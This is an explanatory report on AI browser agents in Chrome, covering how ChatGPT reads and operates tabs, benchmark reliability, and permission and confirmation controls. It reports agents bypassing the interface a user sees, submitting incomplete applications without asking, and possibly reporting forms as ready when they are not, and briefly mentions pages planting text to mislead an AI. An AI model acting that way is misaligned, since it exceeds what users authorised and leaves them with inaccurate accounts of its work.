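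Claude can request a login from 1Password, and the user approves each request with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* described this in November as a beta feature for macOS. 1Password also lists ChatGPT Work and dots among the agents it supports, but the saved logins OpenAI announced in December are for dots in the cloud browser. OpenAI's documentation for the Chrome extension still mainly covers sites where the user has already signed in.

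By early December 2026, the three products were available as follows:

| | ChatGPT extension | Gemini auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | All plans, but tab control on Free and Go is uncertain | Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra | All paid Claude plans |
| Browsers | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi | Chrome | Chrome |
| Phones | No Chrome control on phones announced | Android, but not iPhone | None |
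| Start of a task | ChatGPT asks before using a new website | The user reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task" | Claude starts work and checks its own actions |

Gemini's availability also depends on the country. In August, Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* that Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States were getting auto browse on Android. Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that by mid-October Google had enabled it for the same two plans in India, on computers and Android phones.

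Google extended auto browse to the cheaper AI Plus plan on 3 December, but only in those two countries. It sells that plan in more than 160 countries and territories, as McNeal (2026) points out in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Google's help page, which predates that expansion, lists daily limits of 20 multi-step tasks for Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra subscribers.

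By default, Claude stops to ask for approval less often than Gemini. Anthropic's side panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which a separate safety check compares each action with the user's request and Claude pauses only when something needs approval. Users can instead approve actions themselves, or turn off both the approval requests and the safety check.

Gemini begins with a plan the user has to accept, and Google says Gemini is meant to ask again before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data. It may hand the task back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. By default, ChatGPT asks the user about each new website but does not ask them to approve every click on it.

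An agent that asks fewer questions may still be allowed to do less. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, written before the general release, bars Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files in any mode. Claude might therefore compare the electricity tariffs without interrupting the customer but leave any payment to them. Gemini would ask more questions but could fill the shopping basket and bring the user to the final button.

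Both rivals' agents are also starting to work outside the user's Chrome. Anthropic began adding a built-in browser to its desktop app in November, although existing Claude in Chrome users keep the extension as their default. Google's cloud agent, Gemini Spark, can keep working after the user closes their laptop. Digital Trends reported in July that Spark could now use the user's Chrome logins and saved passwords through auto browse, starting in the United States. If auto browse still runs on the user's device, as it did at launch, Spark would be unable to use those logins and passwords while the laptop is closed.

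Claude can similarly operate Chrome from another device only while the desktop app is open and connected on the user's computer. But its side-panel conversations are stored with the user's account, so someone can start one in Chrome and continue it on a phone.

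## How ChatGPT reads open tabs in Chat mode

When someone asks Chat mode about their open tabs, the extension copies content from those pages into the conversation, and ChatGPT answers from the copy. OpenAI has documented how users start this and what it keeps afterwards, but much of the process in between has to be inferred from how Chrome extensions work.

### From the tab to the model

1. The user asks about a page. They can open ChatGPT from Chrome's toolbar, and the chat appears beside the page, as OpenAI explains in its guide. According to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's current documentation, they can also mention an open tab, highlight a passage, or right-click the page and choose "Ask ChatGPT". Tagging Chrome does the same job from outside the sidebar.

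2. The extension finds the tabs. This step is partly inferred. Users can mention a tab by name, so the extension must have a list of them. Google explains that an extension with access to a user's tabs and browsing activity can see the addresses and titles of the websites they visit.

3. The extension extracts the content. OpenAI lists page text and screenshots among the things that can enter a conversation, but the method is again an inference. Chrome holds each loaded page as a structured document, known as the DOM, which contains its headings, paragraphs, tables and links. The Chrome Web Store's *Tabchat AI* listing describes another developer's extension that takes the HTML from the DOM and sends it to a language model. OpenAI's extension probably does something similar. A screenshot also captures pictures, but usually only the part of the page on screen.

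4. The content enters the conversation. OpenAI documents this step. The page's text becomes part of the "context", meaning everything the model can draw on when it writes its answer. It stays there, so the user can ask a follow-up question about the same page.

Because ChatGPT works from a copy, its answer can be out of date. A shop page open since yesterday may still show yesterday's price. Chrome also unloads some inactive tabs to save memory, and an extension can then read only the title and address until the page loads again. The extension may also have to leave out some of the text on very long pages, since a model can process only a limited amount at once.

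The ChatGPT sidebar stays with the tab where the user opened it, although, as BGR points out, Chrome lets developers keep a side panel open as the user moves between tabs. The conversation also appears in the ChatGPT app.

### Which tabs ChatGPT can see

Users can ask ChatGPT about one tab or all of their open tabs. The TechRadar reviewer, with four tabs open, wrote "Look at all of my open tabs" and got an answer that drew on all four. França (2026), in *Como usar o ChatGPT direto na barra lateral do Chrome e Edge*, also describes an extension that analyses open tabs and compares information from different pages.

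It is less clear what happens to tabs unrelated to the question. Owen notes that The Verge's report doesn't specify whether users can pick specific tabs when they tag Chrome or whether ChatGPT sees them all. If someone asks about "the couches I have open", ChatGPT first has to work out which tabs contain couches. It could do this from the titles alone, but even those can reveal the subject of an email or a search query. If ChatGPT reads every page instead, the contents of unrelated tabs, such as a payslip, also go to OpenAI.

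Owen advises users to close sensitive tabs before tagging Chrome, which is sensible while the question remains open. Mentioning each tab by name is more convenient and probably narrows what ChatGPT reads, but OpenAI has not promised that this hides the others from ChatGPT. Another option is to keep sensitive accounts in a separate Chrome profile without the extension.

Chrome blocks extensions in Incognito (private) windows unless the user turns on "Allow in Incognito" for that extension, so ChatGPT should be unable to read Incognito tabs by default. OpenAI's documentation for the Codex extension does not cover Incognito windows, so ChatGPT's behavior with that setting on is uncertain.

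Incognito mode would also give only limited protection. It stops Chrome from keeping a record of the session on the user's device, but it doesn't control what happens to a page's text after the extension sends it to OpenAI. Atlas had a private mode, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* reported that nothing from those sessions went into the user's history or memories. OpenAI has announced no equivalent for the extension.

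### Comparing three couches

In OpenAI's couch example, the user has three listings open and wants to know how they differ in size, material, delivery time and returns. The comparison requires twelve facts, and a shop may put each of them in a different place. The couches below are invented, but the pages are typical of online furniture shops.

| | Couch A | Couch B | Couch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | "210 cm wide" | Only in a diagram | "84 inches wide" |
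| Material | "Polyester" | Behind a "Details" button | "Leather" |
| Delivery time | "Arrives in 2–3 weeks" | Shown after the user enters a postcode | "Ships in 10 days" |
| Return policy | "30 days" | "30 days" | On a separate page |

Eight of the twelve facts are in the text of the pages, and ChatGPT should be able to find them. It would have to convert Couch C's width to centimeters, which gives about 213 cm, 3 cm more than Couch A's.

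The delivery times are harder to compare, even though both are in plain text. Couch C leaves the warehouse in ten days, but the shop doesn't say when it arrives. If ChatGPT puts "10 days" next to "2–3 weeks", each entry matches its source, but the comparison is wrong because it makes Couch C look faster when it may not be.

ChatGPT has the most trouble with Couch B. The dimensions are part of a picture, so ChatGPT doesn't get them if the extension sends only text. A screenshot might include them if the diagram is on screen. Whether ChatGPT can read the material depends on how the shop built its page. Some sites load hidden details from the start, so the extension can read them. Others fetch the details only after a click, and Chat mode can't click. It also can't enter a postcode to get the delivery time.

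The user can fix all of this by pressing the button, typing in the postcode, scrolling to the diagram, and opening Couch C's return policy in a fourth tab, then asking again. ChatGPT might also find the policy through a web search, but it could find the terms for another country.

A guess in the table is worse than a gap, because "30 days" is such a common return policy that users are unlikely to question it for Couch C. Owen warns that an AI can misread a page and still sound confident. Users can reduce this risk by asking ChatGPT to quote the shop's wording for each entry and write "not stated" where it finds none.

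Product pages often show similar couches further down, with their own sizes and fabrics, and ChatGPT could attribute those details to the wrong couch. A page can contain text written to mislead an AI model. The ranking may also depend on facts from outside the tabs, since ChatGPT uses information it has about the user in the demonstration Gangwar describes. If the living room size it has is from the user's previous home, it may recommend the wrong couch even if it describes all three accurately.

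### What journalists tried

The most detailed published test, by TechRadar in August, used the July version of the extension. Besides having it plan a Saturday from four tabs, the reviewer tried it on a video and a highlighted passage.

The reviewer opened a half-hour YouTube discussion of Spider-Man and asked ChatGPT for six bullet points, the main differences between the comics and the films, and timestamps for the parts about PlayStation games. ChatGPT gave an overview and pointed to the relevant sections. The reviewer decided in less than a minute whether the video was worth watching. ChatGPT probably worked from the video's captions. If so, it would miss anything shown on screen but not said aloud.

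The reviewer highlighted three dense paragraphs of an astronomy article and asked for an explanation for someone who had never studied physics. The sidebar opened with the passage already attached, and ChatGPT kept to those paragraphs. Highlighting is the most precise way to limit what ChatGPT focuses on, because the user picks the exact text.

The reviewer reported no failures, but the Saturday plan has at least one flaw. The request was for the best Saturday afternoon, but ChatGPT recommended hiking first, because the weather would be best "before early afternoon", and having lunch afterward, so most of the hike would be in the morning. ChatGPT also claimed that its order "minimizes driving". It could know this only if the tabs gave the distances between the trail, the restaurant and the museum, or if it had looked them up. The reviewer did not mention checking this.

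Tom's Guide published seven prompts for the July version and a favourable first impression, but did not include ChatGPT's answers. One prompt asks whether a claim on the page is accurate. To answer it properly, ChatGPT has to check sources outside the open tab.

Both reviewers liked the product and tested it briefly, on pages that mostly showed the necessary information. Neither described a page with missing details or text behind a button. Gangwar and Rijo covered the October release from OpenAI's announcement and did not test it themselves, so the couch comparison is based on OpenAI's demonstration.

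### What "read-only" means

In Chat mode, ChatGPT can copy a tab's content but cannot click, type, submit a form or change anything in the user's account on that site.

The couch comparison fits this definition because the three pages look the same afterward and the shopping baskets are unchanged. The shops probably can't tell that ChatGPT read the pages, because Chrome had already loaded them. The exception would be a tab that Chrome had unloaded, since reloading it counts as a new visit.

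Reading a tab still sends its text to OpenAI. Suppose the tab is a bank statement and the user asks how much they spent on food in October. ChatGPT cannot move any money, but OpenAI receives the list of transactions, perhaps with the account number and the names of people the user has paid. The conversation then appears in the user's ChatGPT history. ChatGPT can answer from the page's text, which does not include the cookie that keeps the user signed in to the bank.

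OpenAI's software, not Chrome, enforces the read-only limit. Chrome may ask users installing the extension to let it "read and change" their data on all websites, and this permission is the same for Chat and Work. The sidebar also offers both modes, so users have to check which one they are in to know whether the limit applies.

### What OpenAI keeps from a tab

OpenAI says in its documentation for the Codex extension that it doesn't store a separate, complete record of the user's Chrome actions. It stores browser activity only when that activity becomes part of the context, for example as page text, screenshots, summaries or messages.

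These terms protect pages that ChatGPT never reads, but they offer little protection once it reads a page, because the page's content is then in the context. After the couch comparison, OpenAI could have the text of all three product pages as well as the finished table. If the extension also put a list of open tabs into the conversation, the same terms would cover the tabs' titles.

OpenAI wrote this documentation for Codex, before the October update. In July, it still told users of the built-in browser to use the "Codex Chrome extension" when a task needed their open tabs. The storage terms appear to have carried over to the ChatGPT extension, because on 26 October Digital Matters reported essentially the same terms from that extension's current documentation. The terms for training, memory and browser history described below come from the Codex documentation, and OpenAI may have revised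 them.

The user's ordinary ChatGPT data controls determine whether OpenAI can train on content in the context. The main control is a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Users who leave it on should assume that OpenAI may train its models on text from their tabs, as it may on the rest of the conversation. Atlas had a second switch, "Include web browsing", that controlled whether OpenAI could also train on the content people browsed. The Codex documentation mentions no separate switch for web pages.

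Codex uses saved memories in Chrome only if the user has turned memories on. In the couch example, turning them off should therefore stop saved facts about the user's home from affecting the recommendation. OpenAI does not explain there whether ChatGPT can save something it reads in a tab as a new memory.

OpenAI also advises users not to send secrets or highly sensitive data through browser tasks unless the task requires it and they are present to review each prompt. Asking a question in Chat about a bank statement sends such data without any click or form to alert the user.

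### Browser history

ChatGPT can compare couches in three open tabs without using browser history, which lists pages the user visited earlier. It would need that history to find "the couch I was looking at last Tuesday" if the user had closed the tab.

In its Codex documentation, OpenAI calls access to browser history an "elevated risk." History can contain search terms and the addresses of a company's internal pages. It can also include activity from other devices signed in to Chrome, so a question asked on a work laptop might bring in searches from the user's personal phone.

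For this reason, Codex needs the user's permission each time it uses the browser history. Users cannot grant this permission permanently, as they can for a website. Any relevant entries become part of the context, so OpenAI stores them on the same terms as page text. The documentation describes this permission prompt for Codex tasks, and OpenAI has not said whether Chat mode can also request history.

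The ChatGPT desktop app has two other kinds of history that are easy to confuse with Chrome's. According to Tom's Guide, its built-in browser can keep a list of visited pages, and ChatGPT can refer to them if the user allows it. On eligible Mac accounts, OpenAI offers Computer History, which captures activity in the apps and websites the user chooses. It is off by default and requires the memories feature.

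## How ChatGPT operates tabs in Work mode

When a user gives Work mode a task in Chrome, ChatGPT looks at the page, picks an action, carries it out and looks again. It repeats this until it finishes, needs the user's help or gives up. Filling in one form can take dozens of rounds. Current models get most single steps right, but because ChatGPT can make a mistake in any round, many long tasks still contain mistakes.

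### The observe-and-act loop

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to register a colleague for a conference, and the registration page is open in Chrome.

1. ChatGPT observes the page. The extension collects a description of it, a screenshot or both, and the model receives this together with the user's request and a record of the steps so far.

2. The model chooses an action. It might decide to click the "Full name" field and type the colleague's name.

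3. The extension carries out the action in the tab.

4. ChatGPT observes the result. If the name is now in the field, the model moves on to the next one. If the page shows an error or a pop-up, the model has to deal with that first.

The model works from separate snapshots of the page, and the page can change between the snapshot and the click. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up that a person would close without much thought. Agents found the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time they clicked.

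An agent can save time by carrying out several actions before it checks the page again. In that test, GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, made about 150 tool calls per task in about 95 rounds. Grouping actions works well for a row of simple text fields but is riskier when one answer changes the rest of the form, because the agent may type into a field that has moved or disappeared.

### Page structure and screenshots

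An agent can read a page's structure (the DOM) or a screenshot of the page. On a form, the structure gives the model each field's label and often whether the field is required. The model can then choose a button without working out where it is on the screen.

However, some pages have buttons with no text label, or draw charts and seat maps as images. A screenshot shows these as the user sees them, but the model has to read small text and work out the position of each control. ChatGPT can use both, but OpenAI has not explained when it uses each.

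OpenAI's models have become much better at finding the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which TechRadar describes as a test of whether a model understands where to interact with an interface, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still missed about one target in fourteen, although in a real task it would usually detect that nothing had happened and could try again.

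### How a click reaches the tab

OpenAI's extension requests Chrome's debugger permission at install. This permission gives an extension access to the tools web developers use to find out why a page isn't working. With these tools, an extension can read a page's structure, take screenshots, send mouse clicks and key presses, run code in the page and watch its network traffic.

An extension can simulate clicks without the debugger, but websites can detect these clicks and some ignore them. Chrome treats clicks sent through the debugger much like those from a real mouse. *Codex for Chrome* says that OpenAI's extension requests such broad permissions because it has to observe and operate any page the user authorises. OpenAI has not published which of the debugger's functions ChatGPT uses.

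The model runs on OpenAI's servers. In the setup OpenAI documented for Codex, the extension communicates with the desktop app through native messaging, a Chrome feature that lets an extension exchange messages with a program on the same computer. For each action, the app sends an instruction to the extension, which carries it out in the tab and returns the result to the app.

The connection can break if a software component called the "native host" is missing. OpenAI tells users who see a message about this to remove and reinstall the Chrome plugin in the desktop app. It has not said whether tasks started in the October sidebar also depend on the desktop app.

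**Tab groups.** Codex opens its tabs for each conversation in a separate Chrome tab group, so the user can see which tabs belong to which task and collapse or close each group.

The tab groups organize tabs but do not protect the user's accounts. *Codex for Chrome* calls the arrangement "isolation", but tabs in different groups share the same cookies and logins, so a tab that ChatGPT opens in its own group can still load the user's mailbox.

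**Site tools.** Some websites offer tools that an AI model can use instead of clicking and typing. For example, a conference site could offer a "register attendee" tool that accepts a name and an email address. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT can use such tools in the built-in browser but not in Chrome. In Chrome, it has to click and type on the page.

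### Filling in a registration form

OpenAI's event registration example shows how the loop works on a form and includes an instruction to stop before submitting it. The brief and form below are invented.

According to the brief, Priya Nair of Northgate Freight will speak on a panel on 11 March and wants to attend both days of the conference. The brief also includes her work email address and her phone number, 07700 900123.

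| Field | In the brief | What ChatGPT should do |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Priya Nair | Type it |
| Organisation | Northgate Freight | Type it |
| Email | Priya's work address | Type it, and check that Chrome hasn't filled in the user's own address |
| Phone | 07700 900123 | Type it, then correct the error described below |
| Type of pass | A panel on 11 March, but attendance on both days | Ask the user |
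| Dietary needs (optional) | Nothing | Leave it blank |
| Emails from sponsors | Nothing | Leave the box unticked |
| "Submit registration" | An instruction to stop | Leave the button alone |

If the form also requires a photo for Priya's badge, ChatGPT may be unable to attach it. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, users should turn on "Allow access to file URLs" in Chrome's extension settings before a task that uploads files from their computer.

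The form offers a free speaker pass for 11 March and a full pass for both days at £240. The brief supports either choice, because Priya is a speaker but wants to attend the whole conference. She misses a day if ChatGPT picks the speaker pass, but if it picks the full pass, her employer may pay £240 that the organisers would have waived for a speaker.

According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and fills routine gaps from context. In Codex, it can continue with other parts of the task while it waits for an answer. If Work mode does the same, ChatGPT could complete a form's remaining fields before the user replies.

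Agents do not always ask when they should. One OSWorld 2.0 task involves a student visa application with missing financial evidence. In the weaker attempts, agents submitted it incomplete instead of asking the user for the evidence.

After ChatGPT types the phone number, the page shows the error "Include your country code". ChatGPT has to notice the error, match it to the right field and work out the country. The number has the format of a British mobile number, so ChatGPT can change it to +44 7700 900123. It then needs to check that the error has disappeared.

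This is the easier case, because the website checks the number immediately. Many forms check entries only when someone clicks "Submit". If ChatGPT stops before that button, as instructed, it may report that the form is ready even though the site will reject the phone number when the user clicks the button.

Typing Priya's name is a reversible step because the user can delete or correct it. Submitting the registration is a committing step because the organisers receive her details and may charge a card, which the user can't undo by editing the page.

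A button's label doesn't always show which kind of step it triggers. "Continue" may open the next page or reserve a ticket. Some sites also save what people type before they submit it. A careful agent has to judge what a button will do from the price, the surrounding text and the stage of the form. OpenAI adds confirmations before some consequential steps, but the user can make the limit clearer by naming the last step ChatGPT may take.

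Stopping early also lets the user check the form. In this example, they should check the pass, price, email address and phone number before clicking "Submit registration" themselves.

### How reliably current models finish tasks

When OpenAI released the October update, eligible users could choose GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, or GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI had begun adding to Work mode on 29 September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 versions of both to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users on 17 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

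OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra include three tests of computer use:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | Long tasks on a desktop computer, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks using a mix of software, code and web access | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding where to click | 76.9% | 92.7% |

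OSWorld 2.0 is the closest of these to Work mode's longer jobs. Its 108 tasks, such as submitting an expense claim with receipts from several places, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. It uses its own versions of email, banking and other sites so that every agent faces the same conditions, and it checks the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints.

A model gets partial credit for each checkpoint it passes, but strict completion requires it to pass all of them. A model that submits an expense claim with the wrong account code could earn most of the partial credit and still fail strict completion.

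OpenAI's launch table gives only partial-credit scores for GPT-6 Astra. For other systems, Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists both partial-credit scores and the share of tasks fully completed. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.7% with partial credit but fully completed only 27.3% of the tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9% and completed 32%. An agent from the company Simular scored 73% and completed 28.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit, but the share of tasks it fully completed is probably near the other systems' range of 27.3% to 32%.

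OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.1 percentage points below Astra, and Steel.dev calculates from this that Sol scored 70.5%. Both OpenAI scores come from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, so they aren't directly comparable with results on the full set.

OSWorld 2.0 also understates how reliable Work mode would be on a simple form. The median task in the first version of OSWorld took a person about two minutes, and several models released before GPT-6 completed around 80% of its tasks. The conference registration is closer to those tasks. A user who asks ChatGPT to gather receipts, check them against bank charges and file a claim should expect results more like those on OSWorld 2.0.

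Users may also get weaker results than the published scores suggest, because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting (roughly, how much the model reasons before acting). The default presets in Work may use a lower setting or a smaller model.

Agents' Last Exam is less specific to browsers. Only 34% of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, so a model can earn much of its score through code and other methods. On this test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, at less than a third of the cost.

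### Single-try and consistent accuracy

A model that can complete a task once may fail on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures this with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variations. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers across repeated tries and variations, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

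The drop is roughly what repetition alone would produce. If its errors were independent, a model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), single-try accuracy on the original questions across all 18 models ranged from 98% in mathematics to 83% in vision.

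The exam doesn't test web forms, but an agent that relies on a screenshot could make similar visual errors on them, such as misreading which box is ticked or which date is highlighted. Reading the page's structure as well may prevent some of these mistakes, because the structure often records the box's state as text.

### How small errors add up

Suppose ChatGPT gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 30 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times:

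0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

ChatGPT would complete about 74% of such tasks and fail about one in four. With 100 steps, it would complete only about 37%.

If ChatGPT checks its work and fixes half its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps leave an error, and its success rate over 30 steps rises to 86%.

| Mistakes that ChatGPT repairs | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 86% | 61% |
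| Four in five | 98% | 94% | 82% |

These figures assume that every mistake can be fixed and that the checks never introduce new ones. A wrong phone number is easy to correct before submission, but an email sent to the wrong person is not, so it makes sense to put the most careful check just before a step that is hard to undo.

The check also has to use better evidence than the original step. If ChatGPT misreads a date in a screenshot, it may well misread it again when it rechecks the same screenshot. It is more likely to catch the error if it compares the date stored in the form with the text of the brief.

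Real errors are not independent, either. If a system had an independent 70% chance of passing each OSWorld 2.0 checkpoint, it would almost never pass all 27, but systems with partial scores of around 70% complete about 30% of the tasks. They seem to do some tasks perfectly and make many mistakes in others, perhaps because one early misunderstanding causes many of the later mistakes. The 74% helps explain why length matters, but it is not a forecast for any particular form.

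### What goes wrong in practice

Before GPT-6, models put very little effort into the repairs that this arithmetic favours. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the agents' activity. Agents sometimes noticed a problem but continued with the original plan.

In the expense-claim task, for example, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, gathered much of the evidence and worked through the expense website, but submitted the claim with some of the daily allowances and attachments wrong. In another task, agents started on purchase orders and then failed to adjust when a colleague's message changed the rules. ChatGPT could likewise fail to apply a correction that the user sends after it has filled in half of a conference form.

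In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers also found that the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by taking data directly from the browser. This shortcut can save time, but the agent may miss a warning or rule that appears only on the page.

OpenAI reports a large improvement in this kind of behaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% on the company's internal computer-use safety test, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better). OpenAI chose the tasks specifically to provoke misbehaviour, so the scores don't show how often it happens in everyday use. The test also covers harmful conduct rather than ordinary mistakes, such as entering the wrong phone number.

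GPT-6 Astra is also faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of OSWorld 2.0, it took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol took about 75. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters the model could fill out forms and navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed". Fortune (2026) described the demonstration video OpenAI showed the reporters as seamless, "albeit staged".

Companies are building their own agents on the same models. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* reports that Asana, which makes project-management software, made its browser agent five times faster and cut the estimated model cost per run from roughly $36 to $0.47. Asana used GPT-6 Astra to find inefficiencies in the agent, so changing the model was only part of the improvement.

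There are few independent tests of the October extension. The most useful hands-on account of Work mode on real websites is still Voorhees's August trial of the cloud browser, in which logging in caused more trouble than the tasks that followed.

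## Permissions, website approvals and confirmations

An agent working in someone's signed-in accounts will sometimes do the wrong thing. Four kinds of control can limit the damage, and they don't all depend on the same company.

| Control | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Install permissions | Chrome | When the user installs the extension |
| Website approvals | OpenAI's software | When ChatGPT wants to use a new website |
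| Action confirmations | OpenAI's software, if it recognises the step as consequential | Just before a step such as a payment |
| Administrator settings | OpenAI's software, or Chrome if the employer manages the browser | Throughout, on work accounts |

Once the user has installed the extension, Chrome by default lets it act on almost any site. The narrower limits depend on OpenAI's software working as described, because Chrome does not check OpenAI's website approvals.

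### The Codex extension under a new name

The ChatGPT extension is the Codex extension from May, renamed and updated. In its May documentation, OpenAI linked to a Chrome Web Store item with an ID beginning "hehggad". Slashdot linked to the same ID when it covered the October update, and an extension's ID doesn't change. OpenAI renamed the extension some time between its July help page and 31 August.

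OpenAI's store listing for *Codex* showed 11 users in May. By 19 October it showed 7,000,000, according to Digital Matters. In May, OpenAI also offered a separate add-on, ChatGPT search, which changes Chrome's default search engine. TechRadar dates the ChatGPT extension to 2024, but is probably referring to ChatGPT search.

The shared ID affects what existing users had to accept. *Browser extension permissions* (Rijo, 2026) explains that if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Updates that change only the code install silently. Someone who installed the extension in May to help with programming may therefore have received the October features without seeing a new permission prompt.

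### What Chrome asks users to accept

OpenAI's Codex documentation from June lists eight permissions that Chrome's prompt "may include". Digital Matters reports essentially the same list from the October documentation.

| Permission | What it lets the extension do |
|---|---|
| Access the page debugger | Inspect a page, take screenshots, click, type and run code in it |
| Read and change all your data on all websites | See what a page contains, including email and account details, and alter it |
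| Read and change your browsing history on all your signed-in devices | Look up or delete records of pages visited, including on another computer or phone |
| Display notifications | Show alerts on the user's desktop |
| Read and change your bookmarks | See, add, edit or delete saved pages |
| Manage your downloads | Start, pause or cancel downloads and look through the list of past ones |
| Communicate with cooperating native applications | Exchange messages with programs on the computer, such as the ChatGPT desktop app |
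| View and manage your tab groups | See, name, rearrange and collapse groups of tabs |

According to Rijo, Chrome gives no separate warning for several powerful permissions, including those for cookies and for inserting code into pages, so users can't tell from Chrome's prompt whether an extension has them.

Chrome also offers developers a much narrower permission, which gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user clicks the extension. That would suit a tool that explains one article, but not Work mode, which has to move between sites and keep working in the background.

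In Chrome's extension settings, users can give an extension access only when they click it, only on sites they choose, or on all the sites it requested, which is the default. OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT behaves under the two stricter settings, and it is unclear whether they also limit the debugger, so they are worth testing before anyone relies on them.

### Website approvals

When ChatGPT asks to use a new website, it requests permission for the whole host, such as example.com. In June, users could allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Digital Matters reports that in October the choices were to allow once, allow a site, or allow all sites.

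In company accounts, an ordinary "once" approval covers either ChatGPT's work on a single message or the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. Under the longer setting, someone who lets ChatGPT use their webmail in the morning won't have to approve it again if they return to the same conversation that evening.

The prompt also doesn't separate reading from acting. A user who allows mail.google.com so that ChatGPT can find a receipt has also allowed it to act on the site where they send email. If they have two Google accounts, both use that host.

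**Allowlist and blocklist.** ChatGPT can use sites on the allowlist without asking again and should not use sites on the blocklist. If the user removes a site from either list, ChatGPT asks before using it. According to OpenAI, users can review their choices in the desktop app by going to Settings > Computer use and selecting "Manage" next to Chrome.

The built-in browser and the cloud browser have their own settings pages. OpenAI does not promise that a site blocked in one browser is blocked in the others. Someone who wants to block ChatGPT from their bank's website would need to check the settings for all three.

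OpenAI describes these approvals for browser tasks, which start in Work or Codex. It has not said whether Chat mode requires the same approval before reading an open tab.

**"Elevated Risk" settings.** OpenAI puts this label on two items in the Codex documentation. The first is "Always allow browser content", which lets ChatGPT use websites without asking first. OpenAI advises against the equivalent setting in the cloud browser. The second is access to browser history, partly because a misleading page could make ChatGPT more likely to copy history entries elsewhere.

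OpenAI may have changed the rule, in place in June, that users must approve access to browser history for each request. Its November page for administrators lists history among the capabilities for which members may be able to save an approval across all websites. It is safer for users to check their settings than to assume ChatGPT will ask every time.

### Which actions need confirmation in Chrome

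OpenAI has not published a list of action confirmations specifically for the user's own Chrome. The closest is in its guide to site tools, where OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT asks before:

- sharing personal information
- making purchases
- deleting data
- changing account permissions
- sending messages on the user's behalf.

Site tools work only in the built-in browser, but OpenAI says they follow the same confirmation requirements as "other browser tasks", so the list very probably applies in Chrome too. In the May store listing, OpenAI also promised that Codex "always asks before sensitive actions".

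For the cloud browser, OpenAI has a more general rule that ChatGPT should ask before any step that is hard to undo or that commits the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. The rule does not mention messages, but it probably covers sending an email, since that is hard to undo.

Approving a website should not count as permission for a later action. According to the site-tools guide, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will send it and why. It then asks for confirmation immediately before sending the information, even if the user has already approved the website or the task.

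The rules for files are less clear. In May, OpenAI promised that Codex would ask before uploading or downloading files. By November, some members could save approvals for uploads and downloads on all websites, if their administrator allowed it. Users who have saved these approvals may not see another request when ChatGPT attaches a document.

OpenAI offers "auto-review", in which software checks eligible browser actions, so some requests may not reach the user. OpenAI does not list which actions are eligible. Administrators can turn auto-review off for every site or for particular ones.

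Confirmations are harder to enforce than website approvals. OpenAI's software can enforce an approval by comparing a site's host with a list. It can ask for a confirmation at the right moment only if it works out what a click will do, which a label such as "Continue" may not show. OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT fails to ask for a confirmation in users' own Chrome.

### What administrators can switch off

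Enterprise and Edu administrators can stop ChatGPT from using Chrome through the extension without turning off the built-in browser. They can also disable the built-in browser, ChatGPT's use of it, and Computer Use, the feature that operates desktop applications.

If they leave Chrome control on, OpenAI lets them restrict it in more detail:

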